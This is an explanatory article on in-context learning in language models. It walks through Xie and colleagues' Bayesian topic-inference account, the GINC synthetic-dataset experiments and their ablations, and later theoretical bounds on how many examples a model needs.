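# Why in-context learning can fail when every token transition was in the training data

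## What in-context learning is and what a model learns from token transitions

A language model learns in context when it gets better at a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the basic training in *Speech and Language Processing* as just this prediction exercise, repeated over an enormous amount of text.

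The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Until then, researchers had usually adapted a model to a new task by fine-tuning, which changes its weights through further training on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put between 10 and 100 worked examples in the prompt, followed by one unfinished example, and took the model's continuation as its answer. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still defines in-context learning as a frozen model performing new tasks from a few input-output pairs.

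*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", after which GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt contains no instruction to give a nationality. "Marie Curie was a physicist" and "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would also be good English, and only the two earlier examples favour "Polish". Nobody had trained GPT-3 on this kind of exercise, and ordinary text seldom jumps from one person to another like this. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns something new here or recognises a pattern from its training data, and the definition covers both.

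### Token transitions

A token transition is one token followed directly by another, such as "was" followed by "German". (Linguists call the pair a bigram.) A corpus contains a transition if the pair occurs anywhere in it. A transition table has a row and a column for every token, and each cell holds the number of times the column's token comes straight after the row's token. Dividing by the total for the row turns counts into probabilities:

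P(b | a) = count of "a b" ÷ count of "a"

Jurafsky and Martin do this calculation for 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is about 0.33. Most of the cells in the tables they print are zero, because most pairs of words never occur next to each other in these sentences.

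A predictor with only this table can use only the last token of the prompt. In the Curie prompt that token is "was", so the predictor would return whatever most often follows "was" in the corpus, whether the prompt is about Marie Curie or someone else.

Real models learn the table and much more. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a transformer (the standard design for language models) with all its layers removed can at best approximate the transition probabilities. In complete models, the same direct route from input to output often seems to carry pairs like "Barack" and "Obama" that no general rule of grammar covers. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) searched for the table in trained models of up to a billion weights. In one of them, Pythia 1B, it found a subset with 0.17% of the weights (not counting those that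 encode the tokens themselves) that nearly reproduces the table's predictions when the other weights are set to zero. The improbability this subset assigned to each token had a correlation of 0.96 with the table's, compared with 0.63 for the whole model. Models rely heavily on transitions early in training and less so later, but deleting the subset from a finished model still damages it drastically.

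The table contains no information about documents. For example, imagine two invented corpora, each with two short documents in which every line gives a name and one fact. In the sorted corpus, one document gives only nationalities and the other only occupations. In the mixed corpus, both documents contain a mix of nationalities and occupations.

| Transition | Sorted, document 1 | Sorted, document 2 | Mixed, document 1 | Mixed, document 2 | Total in either corpus |
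|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein → German | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Einstein → physicist | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gandhi → Indian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gandhi → lawyer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Curie → Polish | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Curie → chemist | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the same for both corpora, so their transition tables are identical, but the corpora support different predictions. Each corpus could be scaled up to thousands of documents, with a coin toss choosing the kind of fact for each document in the sorted corpus and for each line in the mixed corpus. A reader of the sorted corpus who has seen "Einstein German, Gandhi Indian" could then be certain that "Polish" follows "Curie". In the mixed corpus, "Polish" and "chemist" would be equally likely after "Curie", however many lines came before.

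A model can learn statistics that keep some of this. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) approximates a transformer's weights with a few corpus statistics, including a map of transitions and, for each token, the average of the tokens in its wider context. In the sorted corpus, that average would place "German" near "Indian" and never near "lawyer", which the transition counts cannot do.

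### Topics and hidden Markov models

The sorted corpus has what Xie and colleagues call a latent concept, here called a topic. A topic is a hidden variable, not named by any token in the document, that determines the document's statistics, such as which token tends to follow which. Their example is a set of short biographies, in which a name leads to a nationality, the nationality to an occupation, and so on. A reader who recognizes a biography from its first few sentences can predict much of the order of what follows. Xie and Sewon Min take a broad view of what a topic may include in a post for the Stanford AI Lab blog. For news articles, it would cover the vocabulary, the layout, and the relation between a story and its subject heading.

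Xie and colleagues used hidden Markov models to turn this into something they could generate and measure. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each step. In the 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a climatologist who has lost the weather records for one summer but has a diary of how many ice creams a man ate each day. The weather is the unseen state. The man eats three ice creams with probability 0.4 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold day, so an entry of "3" makes a hot day more likely but not certain. The entries for neighbouring days also help, because the weather on one day affects the odds for the next.

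In the version that Xie and colleagues built, each unseen state is a pair, made of an entity (say, Einstein) and a property (say, nationality). A lookup table turns the pair into a token. For a biography it would work like this:

```
topic:   biography (name, then nationality, then occupation)

state:   Einstein + name  →  Einstein + nationality  →  Einstein + occupation
                ↓                      ↓                          ↓
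token:      "Einstein"             "German"                  "physicist"
```

The entity changes slowly and the property changes quickly, as in a paragraph that gives one fact after another about the same person. The topic sets the probabilities of moving from one property to another. A different topic could use the same people and the same lookup table but go straight from name to occupation.

A mixture of hidden Markov models adds one step at the start of each document. The generator picks a topic at random, then uses it to generate the whole document. The sorted corpus is a crude example with two topics. Because the topic stays the same throughout a document, the beginning is evidence about the end, and a model can use that evidence to predict the next token better.

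### Inferring the topic from a prompt

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to use it:

P(topic | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | topic) × P(topic)

On the right, P(topic) is how common the topic is among the training documents, and P(prompt | topic) is how probable the prompt would be if that topic had generated it. The result, scaled so that the probabilities of all topics add up to one, is the posterior: the probability of each topic after the prompt. The best prediction then averages over topics, weighting each one by its posterior:

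P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | topic, prompt) × P(topic | prompt)

Each further example in the prompt adds evidence, so the posterior probability of topics that fit the examples badly falls, usually quickly. Once a single topic holds nearly all of the posterior, the average is effectively that topic's prediction. Xie and colleagues propose that in-context learning works this way. All the examples in a prompt share a prompt topic, which the model must infer to answer correctly, and more examples make the inference more certain without changing the model's weights.

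Prompts, however, contain jumps that ordinary documents lack. A biography does not normally go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and every such jump between examples adds noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that the prompt's topic is one of those that generated the training data and that the evidence within the examples outweighs the noise between them. The proof applies to an ideal predictor that matches its training data exactly, and does not describe how a network computes its predictions.

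One part of that machinery, the induction head, is fairly well understood. It is a kind of attention head, a transformer component that moves information from one token's position to another's. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it, so after "A B … A" it raises the probability of "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. The first copies to each position the identity of the token just before it, and the induction head uses those copies to find positions that come right after earlier occurrences of the current token. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it is not a stored table of token pairs.

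Literal copying would not solve the Curie prompt. The current token is "was", which earlier came before "German" and "Indian", so an induction head would raise the probability of one of those words. Predicting "Polish" requires a fact about Marie Curie that is stored in the weights. Olsson and colleagues suspect that heads in larger models also match similar tokens, not just identical ones, which would bring them closer to handling tasks like this. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

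A transition can therefore help a model in two ways, as a regularity of the whole corpus or as a regularity of the text at hand. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) built training data that a model could predict well only by using both. Most transitions between characters followed a single table, estimated from Shakespeare and shared by all sequences. The exceptions were a few trigger characters, each of which was always followed by the same character within a sequence but by different characters in different sequences. When the triggers stayed the same throughout training, a two-layer transformer predicted the characters that followed them with over 99% accuracy once each had appeared in the sequence. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%. The two-layer model learned the shared table first and developed the induction head later. In *The Evolution of Statistical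 Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew a new table for every sequence, so that only counts from the context were useful, and their small transformers learned to make those counts.

### Low curves and flat curves

Researchers usually measure in-context learning with the in-context curve, which plots accuracy on the final item of a prompt against the number of examples before it. Only the curve's slope is evidence of in-context learning, because it shows whether the examples helped, while the height shows how often the model is right. Olsson and colleagues instead measure the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which doesn't require a particular task.

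GPT-3 gained more from examples on TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, than on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, though it scored higher on CoQA. Brown and colleagues report that its CoQA score rose from 81.5 with no examples to 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2%.

A predictor that learns nothing from the prompt can still be perfectly accurate on one kind of prompt. Suppose nationality documents were nine times as common as occupation documents in the sorted corpus above. A predictor that used only the pooled transition table and always gave the most likely continuation would get every nationality prompt right and every occupation prompt wrong, however many examples the prompt contained. Its curve would be flat at 100% for nationality and flat at zero for occupation.

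Telling the cases apart requires test items that a model cannot answer from its weights alone. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) does this with two tests of a small transformer trained on sequences of four token pairs and a query. One test uses only rare tokens, so the model has to get the answer from the matching pair in the context. The other uses only common tokens and removes the matching pair, so the model can use only the transition statistics in its weights. A high score on the common-token test is weak evidence of how the model will do on the rare-token test.

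When Xie and colleagues trained small transformers on random data, in-context learning failed even though the data contained every possible token transition. This raises the question of what else a corpus must contain for in-context learning to work.

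## The experiment in which every transition was seen and learning failed

Nobody can list the topics in the web text GPT-3 was trained on, let alone remove one and retrain the model. Xie and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates an artificial language with known topics. They called the dataset GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset). Their smallest transformer took 50 minutes to train on it, so they could change one factor at a time and retrain.

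### How the program generates GINC

The program starts with a lookup table that has 10 rows for entities and 10 columns for properties. The first column contains only backslashes, which separate the examples in a prompt. The program fills each of the other 90 cells with a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50 meaningless tokens, such as "l" and "aw". Other versions of the dataset use 100 or 150 tokens. Every document uses the same table, and each of its 100 cells is one hidden state. Because there are more cells than tokens, many tokens appear in several cells, and seeing one of them is not enough to identify the state that produced it.

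A topic is a 10-by-10 matrix with the probability of moving from each property to each other property. To make one, the program generates 100 random permutations of the properties, each of which gives every property exactly one successor, and takes their weighted average:

weight of permutation i ∝ exp(uᵢ / t)

Here uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a setting called the temperature. At the usual temperature of 0.1, the heaviest permutation typically gets about a tenth of the total weight. A topic therefore makes some successors much more likely than others but doesn't make any of them certain. GINC has five topics, all equally common.

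The entities follow a separate matrix, shared by all five topics, that keeps the same entity for at least 90% of steps. When Xie and colleagues removed this extra persistence, in-context learning still mostly worked, though less well with the 50-token vocabulary.

To write a document, the program picks one of the five topics and takes 10,240 steps from state to state, printing each state's token. A thousand documents make a corpus of about 10 million tokens. The transformers read at most 1,024 tokens at once, about a tenth of a document, and these all come from a single topic.

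For a prompt, the program picks one of the same five topics and one starting property. Each example begins with a fresh random entity at that starting property, follows the topic for 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, and ends with a backslash. The last example lacks its final token, which the model has to predict. Here is an invented miniature, with three-token examples:

```
            property 1   property 2   property 3   property 4
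entity 1        \            c            f            k
entity 2        \            m            b            c
entity 3        \            t            h            d

prompt:     c f k \ m b c \ t h
```

Both complete examples go from property 2 to property 3 to property 4, so the answer is "d". If the topic usually went from property 2 to property 3 and back, the examples would have been "c f c" and "m b m", and the answer would be "t". The prompt ends in "h" in both cases, so a table of token transitions cannot determine the answer. The model needs the earlier examples to identify the topic, and it must also identify the entity.

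Xie and colleagues generated 2,500 prompts for each example length and each number of complete examples, from 0 to 64. They counted a prediction as correct only if it was the most probable token under the prompt topic. A perfect predictor could therefore score 100%, even though the language is random.

### Accuracy on ordinary GINC data

Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The table gives the results for the 50-token vocabulary and prompts with 64 examples of 10 tokens each, averaged over five training runs. Validation loss is the average penalty for the model's predictions on documents held out of training, and lower is better.

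| Model | Weights | Validation loss | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% (± 5.7) |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% (± 7.1) |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% (± 3.4) |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% (± 1.1) |

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The one in this experiment beat every transformer, with fewer weights than any of them.

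A larger vocabulary made the task easier, even though it gave the models more wrong answers to choose from. With 150 tokens, the 4-layer transformer reached 92.8% accuracy. Xie and colleagues explain that fewer cells share each token when the vocabulary is larger, so each token is better evidence about the hidden state. Some of the errors in the table above are therefore probably failures to identify the hidden state, which a model can make even when it has identified the right topic.

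The 12-layer and 16-layer transformers have the same validation loss, so they predict documents equally well, but they differ in how accurately they learn from examples. The Bayesian theory cannot explain this difference because it describes a predictor that matches the training data exactly, and any two such predictors would give the same answers to every prompt.

The comparison between 12 and 16 layers is weak evidence on its own. The intervals overlap, the two models used different learning-rate schedules, and the gap disappears with 150 tokens (98.4% for 12 layers and 98.1% for 16). The LSTM provides stronger evidence. Its loss is slightly worse than that of the 12-layer transformer, yet its accuracy is almost 15 points higher, well outside the intervals. However, the LSTM made ten passes through the training data and the transformers made five, so its design may not explain the whole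 difference.

The discrepancy probably arises because prompts look very unlike documents. The loss is averaged over ordinary text, so a model's behaviour on strange sequences of short examples hardly affects it. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee in-context learning, and a corpus with the right structure doesn't determine how well a given network will use that structure. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models, but leave the question open. The Stanford AI Lab post lists model size, architecture and training objective among the influences the theory doesn't cover.

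### Three changes that stopped the learning

Xie and colleagues then ran three ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of the setup to see its effect. They used the 4-layer transformer and the 50-token vocabulary, which had the lowest accuracy of the combinations they had tried. The ranges below are approximate readings from their graphs and cover all four example lengths. Random guessing among 50 tokens would score 2%.

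| Training data | Prompts | Accuracy | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five topics (ordinary GINC) | Same five topics | 60.2% at best | Rises with more examples |
| One topic | Source not specified | 20–26% | Flat and low, but well above chance |
| Random transitions | Source not specified | 1–3% | Flat and at chance |
| Five topics (ordinary GINC) | Five unseen topics | 9–13% | Nearly flat and low, but above chance |

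All three in-context curves are flat or close to it, so the examples in the prompt helped little or not at all. But the curves' heights differ by a factor of about ten, which suggests that the three models had learned quite different things in training.

On unseen topics, the model's accuracy was close to one in ten. A predictor that knew the current entity but nothing about the topic would do about as well, because it would have ten cells to choose from. The model could have learned the lookup table and the persistence of entities from its training on ordinary GINC, and both still hold in prompts from new topics. It seems to have kept this general knowledge of the language but failed to learn the new topic, even from as many as 64 examples.

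The height of the one-topic curve is more puzzling. If the prompts came from the single topic in the training data, the model would have had no topic to infer, and its accuracy should have been flat but high. If they came from all five original topics, the low accuracy makes sense. The model would do well on the one-fifth of prompts that matched its training and get about one in ten of the rest right. With 80% accuracy on the matching prompts, for example, the average would be 24%. This is a reconstruction, and Xie and colleagues don't confirm it. If it is right, most of the prompts in this test came from topics the model had never seen, so this test overlaps with the one on unseen topics.

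### What the random corpus may have contained

The random corpus produced the most quoted of the three results. Xie and colleagues describe this corpus in one sentence of their main text and in a similar caption, as random data that "contains all possible token transitions". They conclude that the mixture of topics matters and that seeing diverse transitions is not enough.

The paper doesn't explain how the random data was generated. The README for its code, *GINC small-scale in-context learning dataset*, has instructions for generating ordinary GINC and running all the experiments, but it doesn't describe the random corpus either. Several very different procedures would fit the written descriptions, though the scripts the README refers to may show which one was used.

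If the program drew every token independently and with equal probability, the earlier tokens would carry no information about the next one, and the best prediction would always be 2% for each token. A model trained on such data would not improve its predictions by learning a lookup table, tracking an entity, or using its context in any other way.

Alternatively, the program might have kept the table and the persistent entities but made all moves between properties equally likely. The model could then have learned everything about the language except its topics, and it should have scored about one in ten, as it did on unseen topics. Or the program might have drawn a new random matrix for every document, which would have given the corpus a thousand topics instead of none.

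An accuracy of 1–3% fits best with independent draws, or with some other procedure that discarded the original lookup table. If so, the random corpus lacked much more than topics, and a model trained on it would have failed on GINC prompts regardless of how topics affect in-context learning. The experiment still refutes the claim that training on every token transition is sufficient for in-context learning, but it cannot show which of the missing properties mattered.

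Ordinary GINC data helps fill this gap, because it too gives every transition between hidden states a nonzero probability, though the rarest may not occur in 10 million tokens. The corpus that worked and the corpus that failed therefore differ little in which transitions are possible. If anything, ordinary GINC has fewer, because filling the table's 90 cells with independent draws from 50 tokens leaves out about eight tokens, and no transition involving them can occur.

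The one-topic corpus has the same property. It keeps the table, the entities and a nonzero probability for every transition between states, and removes only the variation in topic between documents. Despite the doubt about its prompts, it is a better controlled test of whether transitions are enough than the random corpus is. A model trained on it could learn how likely each transition is in that one topic, but no document would train it to infer which topic a text came from.

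All three results come from a single small model, a 4-layer transformer. It reached only 60.2% when the data had everything it needed, while an LSTM of about the same size reached 95.8%. Xie and colleagues don't report the ablations for the LSTM or the larger transformers. Any model would fail on independent random tokens, since there is nothing in them to learn, but it is less certain that other architectures would also fail on unseen topics.

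### Three kinds of mismatch

In each failure, the prompts didn't match the training data for one of three reasons: the corpus had no distinct topics, it had topics but not the prompt's, or it had the right topic but no text laid out like the prompt.

If the corpus has no distinct topics, training never rewards the model for working out the topic of a text. This applies to the one-topic corpus and, on the most likely reading, to the random corpus. Adding examples to the prompt cannot help because the model has not learned to use them as evidence about a topic.

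A model that has learned to infer the several topics it was trained on may still fail on a prompt from a new topic. An ideal Bayesian predictor would consider only the training topics, and more examples would move it towards the closest match, even though none was right. The proof by Xie and colleagues doesn't cover this case.

*Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats this failure as a problem of generalization. It divides a model's error on prompts into the error on the training sequences, the extra error on new sequences from the same topics, and the extra error on new topics. In this analysis, the training topics are a sample from a wider distribution, just as the training documents are a sample from each topic. GINC has a very large sample of text but only five topics, so failure on a sixth is unsurprising and is poor evidence about a model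 trained on thousands of topics. Later studies disagree about whether such a model would also fail on a new topic.

In the remaining case, the corpus contains the prompt's topic, but the prompt presents it unnaturally. All GINC prompts do this, including those on which the models succeeded. The entity changes in at most one step out of ten within a document, but each example in a prompt starts with a freshly chosen entity, which differs from the previous example's starting entity nine times out of ten. An accuracy of 95.8% on such prompts shows that an unnatural format does not always prevent in-context learning.

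In one variant of GINC, with 12 topics and 100 tokens, Xie and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.1 to 0.01. Accuracy fell below its level without examples when they added the first few, then recovered as they added more. At the lower temperature, a single permutation typically gets about half of the weight, so most properties have one strongly preferred successor. The jump from the end of one example to the start of the next can then be extremely improbable under every topic, including the correct one. Xie and colleagues suspect that this unfamiliar structure interferes with the model's predictions at first. They note that GPT-3 also did better without examples than with a few on some tests, including LAMBADA, in which a model has to predict the last word of a passage.

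The order of the examples also affected accuracy. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples and gave the 4-layer transformer each set in all 24 possible orders. Within a set, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. The theory gives little reason to expect this, because in the approximation behind the proof, the probability of a prompt under a given topic is roughly a product of one factor per example, and a product is the same in any order. Four examples may be too few for the approximation to hold, or the small transformer may approximate the ideal predictor poorly. Other researchers had already found a similar sensitivity in GPT-3. A single prompt with a few examples is a poor test of whether a model can learn a task in context, because a different order might have given a very different score.

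Longer examples should reduce the effect of the unnatural joins because they provide more evidence per join. They did so on GINC, and Xie and colleagues also tested the idea with GPT-3 on LAMBADA passages of 200 to 300 characters. With five examples of similar length, GPT-3 was right 69.8% of the time. With five examples about twice as long, it was right 70.7% of the time, even though they matched the test passages less well. Repeating the five short examples to make the prompt longer gave 69.6%, while ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The differences are in the predicted direction but small, and Xie and colleagues give no error margins.

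## First explanation: the training data gave the model no topic to infer

In Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, the examples in a prompt do not help a model that has perfectly learned a corpus without distinct topics. This would explain the flat curves after training on random or one-topic data without assuming any fault in the network or its training.

### Deriving the prediction

Write θ for a topic and θ* for the prompt topic. The ideal prediction is the average over topics described earlier, weighted by the posterior, which statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to P(prompt | θ) × P(θ). Dividing every term by P(prompt | θ*), which is the same for every answer, gives:

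P(answer | prompt) ∝ Σ P(answer | θ, prompt) × P(θ) × [P(prompt | θ) ÷ P(prompt | θ*)]

The ratio in brackets is the probability of the prompt under topic θ divided by its probability under the prompt topic. It is always 1 for the prompt topic itself. For any other topic, Xie and colleagues write it as exp(n × r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number as examples accumulate, the ratio shrinks exponentially towards zero and the topic drops out of the sum.

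### Two corpora with the same transitions

Imagine a corpus in which every document is a string of pairs that begin with "a". Half of the documents have topic 1 and half have topic 2, and the topics differ only in which token tends to come after "a":

| Token after "a" | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| c | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| d | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

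A second corpus has no topics. After every "a", the next token is "b" with probability 0.49, "c" with probability 0.49 and "d" with probability 0.02, whatever came earlier in the document. The two corpora have the same transition frequencies.

Now take a prompt with n examples of "a b" and then a final "a". For the corpus with topics, the formula above becomes:

P(b) = (0.90ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.08ⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (0.90ⁿ + 0.08ⁿ)

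| Examples before the final "a" | Posterior of topic 1 | Chance of "b", corpus with topics | Chance of "b", corpus without topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| a b | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| a b, a b | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| a c | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| a d | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Each "a b" multiplies the odds in favour of topic 1 by 0.90 ÷ 0.08, or 11.25, so two examples raise the prediction almost to its maximum of 0.90. In the corpus without topics, adding examples would not change the prediction.

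Rare topics need only a few more examples. If only one document in a hundred had topic 1, the chance of "b" would start at 0.09 and rise to 0.16 after one example, 0.54 after two and 0.85 after three.

Even in the corpus with topics, examples of "a d" don't change what an ideal predictor expects next. Both topics make "d" equally likely after "a", so the examples don't change the posterior over topics, and earlier pairs in a document affect later ones only through the topic. The chance of another "d" therefore stays at 0.02 however often the prompt repeats the pair. The corpus contains the transition from "a" to "d", but no topic in which that transition is the usual one, so a prompt full of "a d" has an unseen topic. In contrast, a person who had read "a d a d a d a" would expect another "d", and an induction head would raise its probability.

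### The distinguishability condition

The worked example leaves out the noise from the joins between examples. Xie and colleagues prove that the evidence wins if the following holds for every wrong topic θ:

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side is the evidence from one example of k tokens. Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly, on average, the token at that position favours the prompt topic over θ. It is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability under the prompt topic and its probability under θ, given the earlier tokens of the example. In the two-topic corpus, the token after "a" contributes 1.98 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

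The right side allows for the evidence against the correct topic that each join can add. Documents on the prompt topic may rarely begin where the examples begin, and this mismatch counts against the correct topic every time an example starts. The term ε_start is log(1/c₈), where c₈ is the lowest probability, across all states, that a document on the prompt topic starts in that state.

The other term, ε_delim, covers the delimiter, the token that separates the examples. A delimiter may be more likely under a wrong topic than under the prompt topic, and then each delimiter is evidence for the wrong topic. The term is 2 log(c₂/c₁) + log(c₄/c₃). c₁ is the lowest probability of moving to a delimiter under the prompt topic, c₂ is the highest under any other topic, and c₃ and c₄ are the lowest and highest probabilities that a document starts with a delimiter.

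Theorem 1 states that if the condition and the assumptions below hold, the predictor's top choice becomes the most probable answer under the prompt topic as the number of examples goes to infinity. No other predictor could then have a lower error rate.

Longer examples help because every token adds to the left side, while the right side is a fixed amount per example. The question's tokens count as well as the answer's, since both come from the topic. If the comparison fails, adding more examples doesn't help, because each one adds another join. Suppose the two-topic corpus had a delimiter ten times as likely under topic 2 as under topic 1. Each delimiter would favour topic 2 by 2.30 nats, more than the 1.98 nats by which an average example favours topic 1. With examples drawn at random from topic 1, the predictor would become steadily more certain of topic 2.

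The condition is sufficient for in-context learning but not necessary, because the proof replaces actual probabilities with worst-case bounds. GINC probably fails the condition. With 100 hidden states, at least one must have a starting probability of 1 in 100 or less, so ε_start is at least 4.6 nats. The most likely move to a delimiter state under a wrong topic is at least 81 times as likely as the least likely one under the correct topic, so ε_delim is at least 8.8 nats. Together the two terms are at least 13.4 nats. A rough estimate from the recipe for GINC's topics puts the evidence in a ten-token example at about 6 nats, less than half of that. Yet the LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy on prompts with examples of this length.

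Xie and colleagues also prove two weaker results for when the condition fails. A wrong topic that the examples cannot rule out must produce text much like the prompt topic's, so confusing the two adds little error. The bound on this extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(k − 1) as the example length k grows. The first result requires topics that vary smoothly, and the second requires a final item of random length. With error terms as large as GINC's, the second bound would allow any error rate until the examples had about 20 tokens. The theory explains why GINC prompts can work, but it probably does not guarantee that they will.

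### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs several things to be true of the training data, the prompt and the model:

- A hidden Markov model generates each document, and the topic sets the probabilities of moving between its states.
- Certain states always produce the delimiter, and no other state ever does.
- The examples in a prompt are independent, have the same length and share one topic.
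- Each example starts roughly as text after a delimiter would start in a document on the prompt topic.
- Under the prompt topic, any state can come after any other, and every token can occur.
- The prompt topic belongs to the family of topics that generated the training data.
- The model matches the distribution of the training data exactly.

Some of these assumptions matter less than others. Xie and colleagues note that GINC prompts may break the one about how examples start, because every example in a prompt begins with the same property, but the models still learned from these prompts.

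The assumption that the prompt topic is in the training family matters much more, as the "a d" prompts show. A theorem in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) relies on the same assumption. It shows that if the training distribution gives the true task a nonzero probability, the posterior concentrates on that task at a rate that depends on the distribution.

No real network satisfies the assumption of an exact fit, least of all on sequences as rare as prompts.

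### How many examples are enough

Theorem 1 assumes infinitely many examples. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves a version for finite prompts. It bounds the number of examples a model needs for its error rate to come within a chosen margin of the lowest possible one, with a chosen level of confidence. That number grows at most polynomially as the margin narrows, the examples get longer or the topics get more alike. This is because, as in the two-topic corpus, the probability of the prompt under a wrong topic, relative to its probability under the correct one, falls exponentially with the number of examples.

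The proof by Wies and colleagues covers mixtures of any kind of topic, not just hidden Markov models. It assumes that the texts on either side of a delimiter are nearly independent once the topic is fixed, that every token has some minimum probability in every context, and that every topic makes up some minimum share of the training data. The guarantee holds even when the labels in the examples are randomly flipped, because the model can still identify the topic from the rest of the text. They conclude that in-context learning, in this setting, is more about identifying a task than learning it.

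The result assumes that the topics are easy to tell apart. The lemma behind it requires each example to provide more than 8 log(1/(c₁c₂)) nats of evidence, where c₂ is the minimum probability of a token and c₁, which is at most 1, measures how independent the texts around a delimiter are. (These are not the constants in Theorem 1.) In a vocabulary of 50 tokens, c₂ cannot exceed 1/50, so each example must provide at least 31 nats. The guarantee therefore applies mainly to long examples from very different topics, although much weaker evidence is enough in the worked example.

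Wies and colleagues also allow the model to fit its training data imperfectly, but they require the error to be small after every possible sequence, including prompts unlike anything in the data. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, object that this is still close to assuming a perfect fit and is hard to verify. They instead derive an upper bound on the model's error from the amount of training data, but the bound is extremely loose. For a vocabulary of 50 tokens and documents of only ten tokens, it would take more than 10⁸¹ training tokens, ignoring constant factors, to bring the bound below 1. A bound above 1 gives no information about the error, because the quantities are probabilities.

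A more useful part of their analysis covers topics that are not equally common. In their bound, each example multiplies the remaining uncertainty about the topic by a factor that depends on how ambiguous the example is, how unequal the topics' shares of the training data are, and how much text from before a delimiter still affects what comes after it. If the factor is below 1, the uncertainty shrinks exponentially. If it is above 1, the bound doesn't guarantee that it shrinks. The result is also stricter than necessary because it requires each example on its own to make the correct topic the most probable one. In the corpus where topic 1 had a 1% share, a single "a b" raises topic 1's posterior probability only to 10%, but three are enough for a good prediction.

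### Training data that never averages out

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem about prompts. Its argument starts from the training loss, which is a sum with one term for each position in the text. The lowest possible value of each term is the uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who knows the source perfectly and has read everything up to that point. A model that minimizes the total loss must reach this minimum at every position. If the source has the same statistics at every position, the minimum never rises as the context grows, and wherever it falls, a well-trained model's loss must fall too.

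How the loss changes along the text then depends on the data and not on the architecture. Riechers and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on sources simple enough to calculate the floor exactly:

| Source | Rule | Floor as the context grows |
|---|---|---|
| Biased coin | Each token is independent | Flat from the start |
| "Golden Mean" | A "1" never comes after a "1" | Flat after one token |
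| "5-3 Golden Mean" | The last five tokens matter | Flat after five tokens |
| "Even" | "1"s between two "0"s come in even numbers | Falls exponentially |
| Two biased coins | One coin for the whole sequence | Falls as the coin becomes clear |

During training, the transformers' losses converged to the calculated curves. The first two rows are the most relevant to the random corpus. If a single transition table generates all the text, a model gains nothing from reading further back than the last token, however many different transitions the table contains.

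A loss that falls along the text is not enough to show that a model is inferring a topic. The "Even" process has no topics, yet the loss keeps falling because more context helps to identify the hidden state. A one-topic GINC corpus also has hidden states to identify, so the loss could fall there for the same reason.

The two coins make up what Riechers and colleagues call a non-ergodic source. A source is ergodic if any one sequence, continued for long enough, has the same statistics as the whole source. The two-topic corpus above is non-ergodic because "b" follows "a" about 49% of the time across the corpus, but about 90% or 8% of the time within a single document, however long it is. Web text is also non-ergodic, since a book about one subject does not become a fair sample of everything on the internet as it gets longer.

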